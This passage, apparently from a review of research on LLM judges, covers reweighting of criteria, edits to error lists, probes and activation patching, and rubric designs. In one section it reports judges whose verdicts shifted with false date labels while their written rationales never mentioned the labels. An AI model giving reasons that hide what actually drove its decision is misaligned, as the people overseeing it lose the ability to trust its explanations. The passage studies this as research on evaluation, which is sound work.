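If a judge notices the right differences but weighs them badly, replacing its weights should improve its verdicts. Cao and colleagues tested this by fitting new weights to reference labels, which record the choices of people, other models or benchmark designers. They fitted the weights on three-quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

This reweighting raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.48% to 71.97%, but much of the gain came from one dataset, RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. In the RM-Bench pairs that Cao and colleagues used, the reference labels always marked the plain answer as better than the more elaborate, formatted one, so a formula could score well just by penalising length and formatting. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

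Reweighting did worse on JudgeBench, which includes many comparisons that depend on correctness. Average agreement fell from 73.22% to 70.86%, and agreement for the strongest judge, Kimi K3, from 93.5% to 80.5%. Kimi K3's ordinary verdicts evidently reflected information that a weighted sum of its comparisons lost. The weights may also have fitted quirks of the training data, because JudgeBench had only 463 pairs for estimating 87 weights.

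Some of the improvement may come from asking more questions and discarding inconsistent answers, rather than from better weights. An unadapted verdict is based on one overall question, while a reweighted one combines 174 answers, two for each quality. To isolate the effect of the weights, one would compare the new formula with one that uses the same 174 answers and the judge's original weights.

Cao and colleagues also compared reweighting with two other methods on four judges. Fine-tuning trained the judge model itself on the reference labels. A rubric prompt named the six qualities with the largest fitted weights but let the judge decide how much each should count. The table shows agreement with the reference labels.

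| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.79% | 66.74% | 70.79% | 66.91% |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.70% | 66.43% | 70.96% | 64.81% |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.78% | 70.80% | 72.46% | 70.16% |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.94% | 73.50% | 75.65% | 68.48% |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.49% | 71.58% | 74.29% | 72.04% |
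| Rubric prompt with six qualities | 66.83% | 68.14% | 73.33% | 68.07% |
| Reweighting with the same six qualities | 68.58% | 70.94% | 73.26% | 70.69% |

Reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges when there were few labels, but fine-tuning did better on the three Qwen models with all 35,156 training labels. Fine-tuning can change what a judge detects as well as how it weighs qualities, and it can learn weights that vary with the question, so it benefits more from extra data. The results come from a single fine-tuning run in each condition, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

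The rubric prompt raised all four judges' agreement with the reference labels, but it did not always bring their weights closer to those that best fitted the labels. For Qwen3.5-4B, agreement rose by 3 percentage points while the weights implied by its verdicts moved further away. The rubric may have changed how the judge compared the answers, but Cao and colleagues could not check this because they did not repeat the separate questions with the rubric.

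A judge can also agree more with the labels without judging better. Choosing the more verbose answer matches the reference 79% of the time on Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, but only 27% of the time on PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark whose labels depend partly on correctness. Weights fitted to Nectar could therefore strengthen a preference for length. Reweighting can make accuracy count for more only if the labels used to fit the weights favour accurate answers.

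### Limits of fitted weights

Fitted weights summarise a judge's behaviour and need not match any calculation inside the model. For example, a judge might treat a dangerous error as decisive and otherwise choose the clearer answer. Logistic regression would still produce a single weight for correctness, between the very large weight the judge gives dangerous errors and the lack of any weight it gives other mistakes.

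The weights are also hard to interpret when qualities overlap. Suppose the more detailed answer is always the more specific one. A weight of 0.8 on detail and none on specificity then predicts the same choices as 0.4 on each, so the data cannot be used to tell which is right. Overlap can also come from the judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models often conflate separate criteria such as fluency and relevance, so that a score for one partly reflects the other.

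The comparisons in JudgeProfile also record only which answer is more correct, not by how much. An answer with one wrong date and an answer that recommends a lethal dose both count as −1 against a correct answer. Cao and colleagues asked the judges how large each difference was but did not analyse the replies. A judge that ignores small errors and penalises serious ones may be weighing them properly, yet the model counts its choices as inconsistent.

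The greatest difficulty in studying noticed but unpenalised flaws is that a separate question can itself lead the judge to detect the flaw. A judge asked which answer is more factually accurate may check facts that it would not check if asked only which answer is better. The models in *Critical or Compliant?* found far more omissions when the prompt named the types of error. Cao and colleagues put every question in a separate call, so a judge's comparison on accuracy shows what it can recognise when asked, but not whether it recognised the same thing when it chose the winner.

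## Experiments that change the judge's written findings, and studies of its internals

Researchers can test whether a judge's written findings affect its verdict by editing those findings. The judge lists the errors in an answer, the researchers change the list, and the judge scores the same answer again with the edited list in place of its own. If the list affects the score, making the errors look worse should lower the score, and deleting them should raise it. If the score doesn't change, the judge probably based it on something else, such as its own reading of the answer.

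### Editing the list of errors

Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, ran this experiment with three open models: Nemotron 70B (a version of Llama 3.1), Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B. Each judge read a text and listed its errors on one quality, such as coherence. For every error, it quoted the passage, explained the problem and gave a severity from 1 to 5. It gave an overall score after listing the errors, on a five-step scale from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent", so the list could influence the score.

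The texts came from three datasets with existing human ratings. HANNA contains short stories, which the judges assessed for coherence, relevance and complexity. SummEval and QAGS contain summaries of news articles. The judges assessed the SummEval summaries for coherence, relevance and factual consistency, and the QAGS summaries only for factual consistency.

Terentowicz and colleagues changed the severity numbers, had a language model rewrite the explanations to sound milder or harsher, or did both. They also deleted errors and added invented ones, which they attached to random passages. The most drastic edit added an error of severity 5 that covered the whole text, with an explanation saying that it "completely compromises the quality of this text". They left out texts in which the judge had found no errors.

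The table gives the share of scores that changed. Each range runs from the least to the most responsive of the three judges.

| Edit to the list | Stories (HANNA) | Summaries (SummEval) | Summaries (QAGS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity numbers lowered by 2 | 21–35% | 22–48% | 21–42% |
| Severity numbers raised by 2 | 22–57% | 28–68% | 21–60% |
| Wording milder by 2 levels | 34–59% | 39–47% | 19–32% |
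| Wording harsher by 2 levels | 19–20% | 33–60% | 8–29% |
| Numbers and wording both milder by 2 | 65–93% | 55–86% | 43–56% |
| Numbers and wording both harsher by 2 | 26–75% | 61–79% | 36–59% |
| One error deleted | 6–28% | 22–49% | 34–37% |
| One invented error added | 7–26% | 23–38% | 19–36% |
| Error said to ruin the whole text added | 19–44% | 50–71% | 24–51% |

The list clearly has some influence, since changing the numbers and the wording together moved many scores. But even drastic edits often left the scores unchanged. After an error said to ruin the whole text was added, 56% to 81% of story scores stayed the same.

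Some of those stories may already have had scores too low to drop much further. Nemotron changed 93% of its story scores when the errors looked much milder but only 26% when they looked much worse, as one would expect if many stories started with low scores.

That can't explain the highest scores. Terentowicz and colleagues show detailed results for one setting, in which Nemotron judged the factual consistency of the SummEval summaries. Nemotron had listed at least one error in every summary that it rated "Excellent", the top score. Over 90% of these summaries kept that score however serious the edited list made the errors sound. These cases resemble noticed but unpenalised flaws, but they don't fully meet the definition, because the prompt set no deduction for each error and the original criticisms may have been trivial or mistaken.

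In the same setting, deleting all but one of the listed errors changed only 32% to 37% of scores. Some of the other scores probably should not have changed, since one serious factual error can be enough to justify a low score.

A few scores moved in the wrong direction. Deleting errors lowered the score in about 1% to 3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some combinations of judge and quality. About 10% of the top-rated summaries in the detailed setting lost their top score when every severity fell by one level, then regained it when every severity fell by two. It is hard to see how sensible use of the list would produce this pattern. Terentowicz and colleagues do not report how often scores changed when the list stayed the same, so some of the changes in the table may be ordinary variation.

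They conclude that judges respond more to how serious an error sounds than to its severity number. Their results support this mainly for edits that make errors look milder. Milder wording changed more scores than lower numbers did in 15 of 18 comparisons (nine combinations of judge and dataset, each with two sizes of edit), but harsher wording changed more scores than higher numbers did in only 7 of 18. Describing a serious error gently may therefore make a judge more likely to score leniently, even if it gives the error a high severity number.

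### What the edits did to one story

In one story, a girl named Agueda visits a healer in the forest because her mother is dying. Gemma listed four problems with the story's coherence, with severities of 3, 2, 3 and 2, and rated it "Fair". When the severities rose by one level and the wording became harsher, the rating dropped to "Poor", one step above the bottom of the scale. It stayed there when the severities rose by two levels, to 5, 4, 5 and 4, although the judge's instructions define severity 5 as a critical issue that makes the story unusable. Adding the ruinous error to the original list also produced a "Poor".

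This example shows a fault in the experiment. Gemma's original complaint was that a sentence jumps abruptly from the fire to a pot within it. The rewritten complaint was that the sentence introduces a "factually inconsistent detail". The rewriting prompt contained only examples about summaries, most of them about factual consistency, and the rewriting model changed the subject of the complaint as well as its tone. A judge of coherence might reasonably give less weight to a complaint about facts. This may partly explain why harsher wording had a weak effect on story scores.

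A more general difficulty is that the judge can still see the text. If the list contains an invented error about a random passage, a careful judge should check the passage and disregard the complaint. If someone deletes a real error from the list, the judge can find it again. An unchanged score therefore does not prove that the judge's original findings had no effect. A cleaner test would hide the text during the second scoring, so that only the list could guide the score.

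The three models also date from 2024, and newer judges may follow their own lists of errors more closely. Some systems avoid the problem by calculating the score directly from the listed errors.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

If a judge can write its reasons to suit a verdict, making it commit to the reasons first should help. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested such a procedure, called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting a passage to support each note. It then scores each quality from 0 to 5 using only these notes, which it may not change, and the total decides the winner.

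Tapwal and colleagues compared this procedure with a plain prompt and with one that named the same four qualities but didn't fix the evidence. The judges were five small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Most of the tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. They then added either labels saying that a language model had written one summary and older software the other, or a meaningless badge. In one test, they showed the judge swapped labels, took its verdict, and then revealed the original labels. In another, they padded one summary with redundant text.

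| Result | Plain prompt | Four qualities named | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge declares a tie between unlabelled paraphrases | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Judge changes its verdict after the labels are corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that echo the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

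Fixing the evidence made the verdicts much less sensitive to labels and padding. Naming the qualities without fixing the evidence made judges more susceptible to padding than the plain prompt did. Tapwal and colleagues had thought judges might reward the extra length and then justify the choice by praising the summary's detail.

However, any procedure that makes judges declare more ties will score better on the tests with paraphrases. Neither summary in these tests has a flaw that the other lacks, so the tests can't show whether a judge that records a serious flaw in its notes will then deduct enough for it. Testing that would require pairs in which one summary has a planted error.

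It is also unclear which part of the procedure helped. The plain prompt and the prompt that names the qualities both ask for the verdict before the explanation, so writing notes first might be enough, even without a ban on changing them. The published prompt for the new procedure includes both summaries and their labels, so the scoring step depends on the judge following the instruction to use only its notes. The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals.

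One result suggests the judges weren't simply following the labels. Under the plain prompt, all of the measured movement went towards the summary the label favoured when the labels were in their original positions, but almost none did when the labels were swapped. A judge that merely preferred one label should have followed it both times.

### Influences that the rationale leaves out

A cue can also affect the verdict without appearing in the rationale. *The Judge Who Never Admits* measures this with false labels. Six judges chose between two answers and gave a short reason, then did the same with the labels swapped. The answers stayed the same, so a systematic shift in the choices had to come from the labels.

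In one experiment, labels presented one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025. On 100 pairs of creative writing, swapping these labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points towards the text labelled 2025. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 16 points and Gemma 3 27B's by 31. None of the three models' rationales mentioned the date.

On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points and Llama 3 70B's by 37, and again neither model mentioned the date. Gemma mentioned it in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Preferring a recent answer to a factual question can be sensible, so these two judges' rationales may have disclosed a defensible reason, though the same preference is much harder to defend for a short story.

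An error might also influence a verdict without the judge acknowledging it, but the study doesn't test this because its labels are not flaws in the answers. The judges also had to keep their reasons concise, which left little room to mention minor influences, but a shift of 71 points is not minor.

People's explanations may have a similar weakness. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) analysed 400 marking records from ten expert tutors who had graded 100 narrative essays. The researchers reconstructed the scores from parts of each tutor's explanation, then removed one part at a time. Removing the passages that tutors had cited as evidence barely changed the reconstructed scores, while removing the rubric information changed them substantially. The researchers suggest that tutors may cite passages mainly to justify a score after the fact. However, the tutors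 didn't mark the essays again, so the experiment tests only the reconstruction. A tutor could have used a passage to choose a rubric level, and the passage would then add nothing to a reconstruction that already included the level.

### Judging without a rationale

Removing the rationale is another way to test whether it affects the verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing every pair in both orders. They normally explained their choice before giving it, but in a follow-up test, a new prompt allowed only the verdict.

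Most judges became less consistent without the explanation. On a harder set, where a single model had written all six answers, the weaker Qwen3-30B became 52% less stable, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as stable or improved. Writing an explanation therefore seems to affect the verdict, at least for weaker judges. But the test measures whether a judge contradicts itself, so a judge that overlooks the same error every time would still count as perfectly consistent.

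Zhang and colleagues also tested the order of the critique and verdict. Their two judges, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, decided whether answers met individual criteria. The judges wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. The researchers then used the verdicts to train other models and measured how well those models performed. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the highest average result in 12 of 16 comparisons.

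A critique written after the verdict can't have improved it, so any difference between that format and the verdict alone must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Many of the differences among the three formats are about as small as that one.

The clearest exception is the 3-billion-parameter judge on science questions, whose verdicts apparently got worse when it wrote its critique first. One model trained on its verdicts scored 0.302 when the critique came first, 0.340 when there was no critique, and 0.346 when the critique came afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then follow it.

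Putting the verdict first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. But judges were more likely to mark a criterion as met when they gave the verdict first than when they wrote the critique first. As a result, they correctly identified more of the criteria that answers met but fewer of those that answers failed. A developer who mainly wants to catch failures might therefore prefer the critique first, even if overall accuracy is somewhat lower.

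### Tracing an error through two small judges

Other researchers study the calculations inside the model instead of its written rationale. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns every word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called activations and passes them to the next layer. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) traced how a planted error affects these activations in Themis and Prometheus, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that were trained as judges.

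They used activation patching, which takes three runs. The judge first rates a sound summary, and the researchers save its activations. It then rates a version with one error. In the third run, the judge reads the flawed version again, but the researchers replace the activations at one chosen place with those saved from the sound version. If the rating moves back towards its original value, that place carried information on which the rating depended. They measure the effect as

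effect = (patched result − flawed result) / (sound result − flawed result)

In an invented example, the sound summary gets 4, the flawed one gets 3, and the patched run gets 3.5. The effect is 0.5, so the patch restores half of the lost rating.

Both judges have 32 layers. Patching the altered word had its clearest effect in roughly the first five layers. Around layers 13 to 15 in Themis, attention (which moves information between words) carried the signal to the end of the prompt, where the judge produces its rating. Later layers turned the signal into a number. The rating became readable at about layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, and the depths were the same for a second set of news summaries.

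Vasava and Jiang describe the early layers as registering the error, but those layers may not represent it as an error. Replacing the activations at the altered word so early is nearly the same as restoring the original word, so the rating should recover even if those layers only encode which word is present.

Some of these patterns also appear in the general-purpose Llama model that Themis was made from. That model changed its rating for only about 39% of the altered summaries, far fewer than Themis did. Training it as a judge seems to have strengthened and reorganised an ability it already had.

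The two judges penalised different types of error by different amounts. Themis settled on a rating of 2 out of 5 for a wrong name or a reversed meaning, 4 for a wrong tense, and about 3 for the other types, so a wrong date got roughly the same rating as a misspelling. Prometheus gave 1 for wrong names and reversed meanings, and 4 for most other errors. These differences look like weighting, since each judge had reacted to the error and then settled on a larger or smaller penalty.

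Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating, because the effect can't be measured reliably when the two ratings are almost equal. This excluded every case where a judge noticed an error but didn't penalise it. The selection also makes the penalties look more dependable than they are. If Themis had ignored nine wrong dates in ten, its typical rating for wrong dates would reflect only the one in ten it penalised. Both judges gave a number without a rationale, so there is no written evidence of what they noticed.

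To study the failure itself, researchers could compare a judge's activations for errors it names in a rationale but doesn't penalise with its activations for errors that do lower the score. Information about the error might never reach the end of the prompt, or it might be present there but outweighed by the answer's merits.

### Information that the verdict does not reflect

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) did include wrong verdicts. The study used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a judge's activations which of two answers people preferred. The probe doesn't change the judge. If the probe is right where the verdict is wrong, the activations contained useful information that the verdict didn't reflect.

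The gap between verdicts and a probe's predictions was largest on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 open models matched the human choice 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A probe trained on the same models' activations matched it 84.6% of the time.

Much of that success could come from length. The shorter answer is usually the better one on this benchmark, and always choosing it is right about 80% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probe. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels.

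This fits the idea that judges represent the right differences but weigh them badly, though it doesn't prove this, because the probe learned from human choices how to combine the information and may be doing part of the judging. The probe also predicts a preference and does not identify a flaw. Mukherjee and Sitaram similarly distinguish between information that a probe can read, activations that affect the verdict, and information that the judge actually used. They provide evidence for the first two but do not settle the third.

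They also found a pattern in the judges' activations that carried their preference for length. Removing it eliminated the preference, but the verdicts agreed with people no more often than before. The judges evidently stopped rewarding length without giving more weight to whatever made the other answer better.

The probe's advantage was much smaller elsewhere. Across eight benchmarks, it beat verdicts averaged over both answer orders by 7 percentage points, though it did slightly worse on two of them. On two other benchmarks, where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probe matched human scores no better than the judges' own scores did. These two tests used only 80 human scores each, but they give no sign that judges scoring this way have better information than their scores reflect.

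## Trials of rubrics and criterion-by-criterion judging

Most people who use LLM judges can't inspect the model's activations, but they can change the prompt, and the usual advice is to give the judge a rubric. That can mean naming the criteria, ranking them by priority, or judging each one in a separate call, and people often confuse the three.

Naming criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity in the prompt can improve detection of flaws, because a judge that reads the word "accuracy" may check facts it would otherwise have skipped. It helps less with weighting, because a list of criteria alone doesn't specify how much a factual error should count against a response.

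A prompt can also rank the criteria, for instance by putting accuracy before completeness. Ranking is meant to change how the judge weighs the flaws it notices. It can't make a judge penalise an error it never found, although a judge that has to put accuracy first may look harder for errors.

With separate calls, the judge reads the same answer several times and scores one criterion each time. Handling one criterion at a time may improve detection, and it prevents the clarity score from influencing the accuracy score. But the judge no longer weighs the criteria against each other, so someone else must decide how to combine the scores. If a medical answer recommends a dangerous dose, and the judge correctly gives it 1 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 out of 5 for four other qualities, a plain average still gives it 4.2.

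Simply naming criteria in a rubric had mixed results in the experiments described earlier. With the FBI study's rubric, GPT-4-Turbo lowered its scores for fewer flawed answers, whatever the type of flaw, but the rubric in JudgeProfile raised agreement with the reference choices.

### Whole reports and single passages

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics on the work of research agents, AI systems that search for sources over many steps and then write a cited report. For each test case, a language model inserted one fault at a chosen place in the record of an agent's work or in its final report. Two annotators confirmed that the altered version contained the fault and the original did not. The set has 140 faults in the agents' reasoning, 132 in their use of tools and 200 in their reports.

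Each judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if the original got the higher score, so a tie counted as a failure. The best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of the reasoning faults, 54.5% of the tool faults and 47.5% of the report faults.

Wang and colleagues also tested four judges under other conditions, varying what they read and how they scored it. The judges read either the whole record or report, or only a single step or passage. They gave either one overall score or a score for each criterion in a rubric, and the researchers averaged the criterion scores. Wang and colleagues call reading the whole work "holistic", so the term refers to how much the judge reads rather than how it combines criteria.

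| Fault and judge | Whole work, no rubric | Whole work, rubric | Single piece, no rubric | Single piece, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process: Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 0.7% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Process: Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| Process: GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Process: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| Report: Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
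| Report: Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| Report: GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Report: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Reading a single piece raised the success rate in all 16 comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that a long record or report dilutes the signs of a fault. Reading one passage could help a judge notice a fault, because there is less text to search, or weigh it, because there are fewer merits to set against it. The success rates come from scores alone, so they don't separate these two effects.

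Rubrics helped all four judges with faults in reports, whether the judge read the whole report or one passage. They helped much less with faults in the agents' process. GPT-5.4 did better with a rubric when it read the whole record, but all four judges did worse with one, some slightly and some considerably, when they read a single step. Wang and colleagues think a rubric can overload a judge, which has to find evidence across many steps, distinguish similar criteria and give several scores instead of one.

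Some of the improvement on reports may come from the scoring method. An average of several scores can take more values than a single whole number, so ties, which count as failures, become rarer. A judge that scored at random and never tied would succeed half the time, so part of the rise in Gemini's success rate from 23.2% to 56.9% may be luck. Comparing how often the altered version scored higher under each method would show how much. The test also counts any deduction as a success, even a fifth of a point for an invented source.

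Asking judges to reason step by step made a rubric more helpful mainly for the stronger judges, and mainly when they judged reports. The effect was mixed when they judged the agents' process.

Judging a work in pieces can also hide a fault, because each step or passage can look reasonable alone. GPT-5.4 and Gemini were better at recognising shallow reflection and drift away from the question when they read the whole work. And because a user doesn't know in advance which passage is faulty, they would have to score every passage, including many sound ones, and then decide how much one bad passage should lower the total.

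### One criterion at a time

The main argument for scoring each criterion in a separate call is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences their ratings of specific qualities. Psychologists have described it in people since 1920. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's style may mark its facts too generously. An LLM judge might be doing something similar when it names an error but still gives a well-written answer 4 out of 5 for accuracy.

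*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging the whole rubric in a single call. The judge returned one verdict per criterion in both set-ups, so the comparison isolates the effect of asking the questions together. Three fast, cheap models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each made 5,003 judgements on nine sets of essays, chatbot replies, dialogues and exam answers that people had already rated.

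Three judges were each tested on nine sets, giving 27 comparisons of accuracy between a single call and separate calls. The two methods were equally accurate to within 5 percentage points in 16 comparisons, 7 were inconclusive, and 4 showed a significant difference. The single call was more accurate for Luna and Gemini on essays by English learners, by about 6 points each. Separate calls were more accurate for Luna on one set of long answers and for Gemini on one set of assistant replies, by about 5 points each. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two essay results remained significant.

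The method did affect individual verdicts. Luna's verdict differed between the methods on 24.3% of the judgements, Gemini's on 11.6% and DeepSeek's on 22.6%. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the single call on about a tenth of the work, 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts changed, respectively. So changing the method changed more verdicts than chance would, but it corrected about as many as it made wrong. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain some of the difference.

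On the learners' essays, the judges were too harsh. Luna's ratings averaged 1.28 levels below the human ratings on a five-level scale with separate calls, and 1.05 levels below with a single call. One possible explanation is that a judge looking only for grammar faults counts slips that a human rater forgives in a readable essay. Separate calls did not do worse on every quality, though. Luna's accuracy on cohesion was 44.6% with separate calls and 32.6% with a single call. Still, a method that makes judges stricter will improve their ratings only where they were too lenient before.

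There are two likely reasons why separate calls didn't help more. They keep the judge from seeing its other scores, but it still reads the whole answer each time, so a polished style can still raise its score for factual accuracy. LLM judges may also have less of a halo effect than people assume. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in 12 judges as the correlation between their scores for different qualities of an essay, after a statistical adjustment. On one set of essays the median judge had a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. But an earlier comparison in the same study, which did not match the scoring guides, suggested the opposite, and the paper treats the question as unresolved.

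Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, largely because the judges' reasoning and explanations made up most of the cost under both methods.

### When a requirement is only partly met

Judges that answer yes or no to each criterion cannot record a small fault, and they use a "partial" category badly when given one. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 141 instructions with several requirements each, such as writing two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". People labelled every requirement as met, partly met or not met. Seven judge models then did the same, seeing all the requirements for an answer in one prompt.

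The share of correct labels is misleading here. People had marked 555 of the 653 requirements as met, so a judge that always said "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time, while the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculated a separate score for each label, which is higher when a judge finds the cases that deserve the label and doesn't use it elsewhere. Judges did well on "yes", worse on "no" and by far the worst on "partial".

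When a requirement was partly met, most judges answered "yes" more often than "partial", although the prompt told them to be strict and not to reward fluency, style or overall quality when an answer violated a requirement. Suppose a request asks for three recipes with cooking times, and one recipe has no time. If a partly met requirement earns half the points, a judge that answers "yes" gives full points instead.

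Some of this may be a weighting failure. A judge may see that one of the three recipes lacks a cooking time and decide that two out of three is good enough, or it may never count the recipes. The study can't tell these cases apart because it compares labels, which are the same in both. Only 33 requirements were partly met, so the rates for individual judges are rough. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that "partial" can be hard to distinguish from the other labels.

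Reasoning before the verdict gave more balanced results across the three labels for all four models with optional reasoning, but it also made some of them less consistent. Over five runs on the same answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not always give the same label for 2.9% of requirements without reasoning and 14.1% with it.

### Reversing the answer or the criterion

If a judge applies a criterion, its verdict should change when the answer stops meeting that criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with case-specific criteria written by clinicians. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to satisfy a given criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

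They then kept the answer fixed and had Mistral reverse the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. A judge that tossed a coin would have changed about half of its verdicts, so this judge often kept the same verdict regardless of the criterion.

An unchanged verdict can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions a particular drug fails both the criterion that it should recommend the drug and the reversed criterion that it should advise against it. Mistral may also have written some answers or criteria that did not do what the researchers asked, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Both models are also small. The best judge that Peng and colleagues tested was about as accurate as human annotators on single, clearly written criteria, so the result applies more to small judges than to judges in general.

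Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. They take this as a sign that the wording of a rubric can influence verdicts, but a more ordinary explanation is that some criteria are easier to meet than others. Anyone who reads "the answer is polite" could guess that most answers pass. The reversal tests are better evidence because the difficulty of the case stays the same.

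Asking a judge about accuracy as a separate question leaves it little else to weigh, but doesn't guarantee that a flaw it notices will affect its verdict. The judge can still give the same verdict it would have given without the separate question.

### Recalling domain knowledge first

A general rubric may fail because the judge doesn't recall the relevant facts. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) tested a remedy called Metacognitive Enhanced Rubric Generation (MERG). The judge first writes out background knowledge about the type of task, including the usual standards and pitfalls. It then lists biases that might affect it, such as a preference for professional formatting. Next, it writes a rubric with five criteria for that task and scores the answer on each one, citing passages from the answer.

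The main example is a pitch to investors for a Chinese education company. In 2021, China's "Double Reduction" policy banned for-profit tutoring of school pupils in some subjects. With an ordinary rubric, Claude 4.5 Opus gave the pitch 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, and both praised its professional presentation. With MERG, Claude lowered its score to 6.5, objecting that the pitch ignored the policy, used placeholders instead of data and contained financial figures that did not add up. GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7 for similar reasons. Gemini's score stayed at 9.9, and it praised the pitch for turning "policy constraints into a competitive advantage".

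Claude's change looks like better detection, since its quoted praise for the pitch contained no legal objection and its later assessment did. The ban can't account for the whole 2.8-point drop, because Claude also found other faults and the two scores come from different rubrics. Gemini counted the legal constraint as a strength, so it did not notice a flaw and then ignore it.

Gemini's opinion may also be more defensible than it looks. The published excerpt describes a company that tutors school pupils, but the fuller assessments by Claude and GPT-5.1 describe one that offers vocational education. A ban on tutoring pupils would not obviously apply to that company. The complaint would then be that the pitch does not explain why its business is legal, which is not a fatal defect.

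In another case, three models scored a draft patent document based on a research paper. GPT-5.1 objected that the draft misused a cryptographic concept and gave it 3.2. Claude gave it 6.4. Gemini gave it 10 and praised "a wealth of invented, credible, and specific details". Gemini had evidently recognised that the details were invented, but it counted them as technical depth under its rubric. Recalling what a good patent document looks like did not lead it to check whether the contents were true.

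A financial report with invented overseas sales figures gives the clearest sign that a task-specific rubric can affect how judges weigh a flaw. All three judges scored it between 4.5 and 4.7. GPT-5.1 described the structure and language as clearly above average, but held the total down because its rubric treated accurate data as essential. Gemini's rubric gave accuracy half of the total weight. These are selected examples, but the judges recognised the report's real merits and still let the invented figures decide the result.

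Song and colleagues mainly report how much the three judges agreed. With MERG, the average correlation between their scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. They argue that the earlier agreement was partly an illusion because all three judges were rewarding the same surface polish. In support, they report that agreement rose on education and academic tasks, where professional standards exist, and fell slightly on literature.

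Lower agreement under MERG does not show greater accuracy, because each judge wrote its own rubric, and judges that score different things will disagree more even if none of them has found an additional fault. A further test by Song and colleagues fits this explanation. Giving the judges the same five headings, while each still wrote its own scoring criteria, raised the average correlation from 0.22 to 0.54 for one model's answers and from 0.25 to 0.70 for the other's. The researchers had no human ratings to compare with and say they can't claim either method is more accurate.

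High agreement among judges does not prove that judging has improved, either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their three LLM judges and a different type of model, which outputs only probabilities, agreed with one another more than with the human ratings on all seven sets that used graded scales. When the other model was confidently wrong on these sets, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. To test whether MERG improves judging, researchers would need to take flaws that experts have already identified, count how many each judge names, and measure how much it deducts for them.

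### Putting the criteria in order

Some judge prompts explicitly put accuracy first. *Inject or Navigate?* (Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare systems that answer questions about legal contracts. The prompt lists five criteria in order of importance: factual correctness, completeness, specificity, honesty about uncertainty and clarity. Under factual correctness, it adds a rule: "An answer with one wrong fact loses to an answer with all right facts". The rule applies even if the correct answer is shorter.

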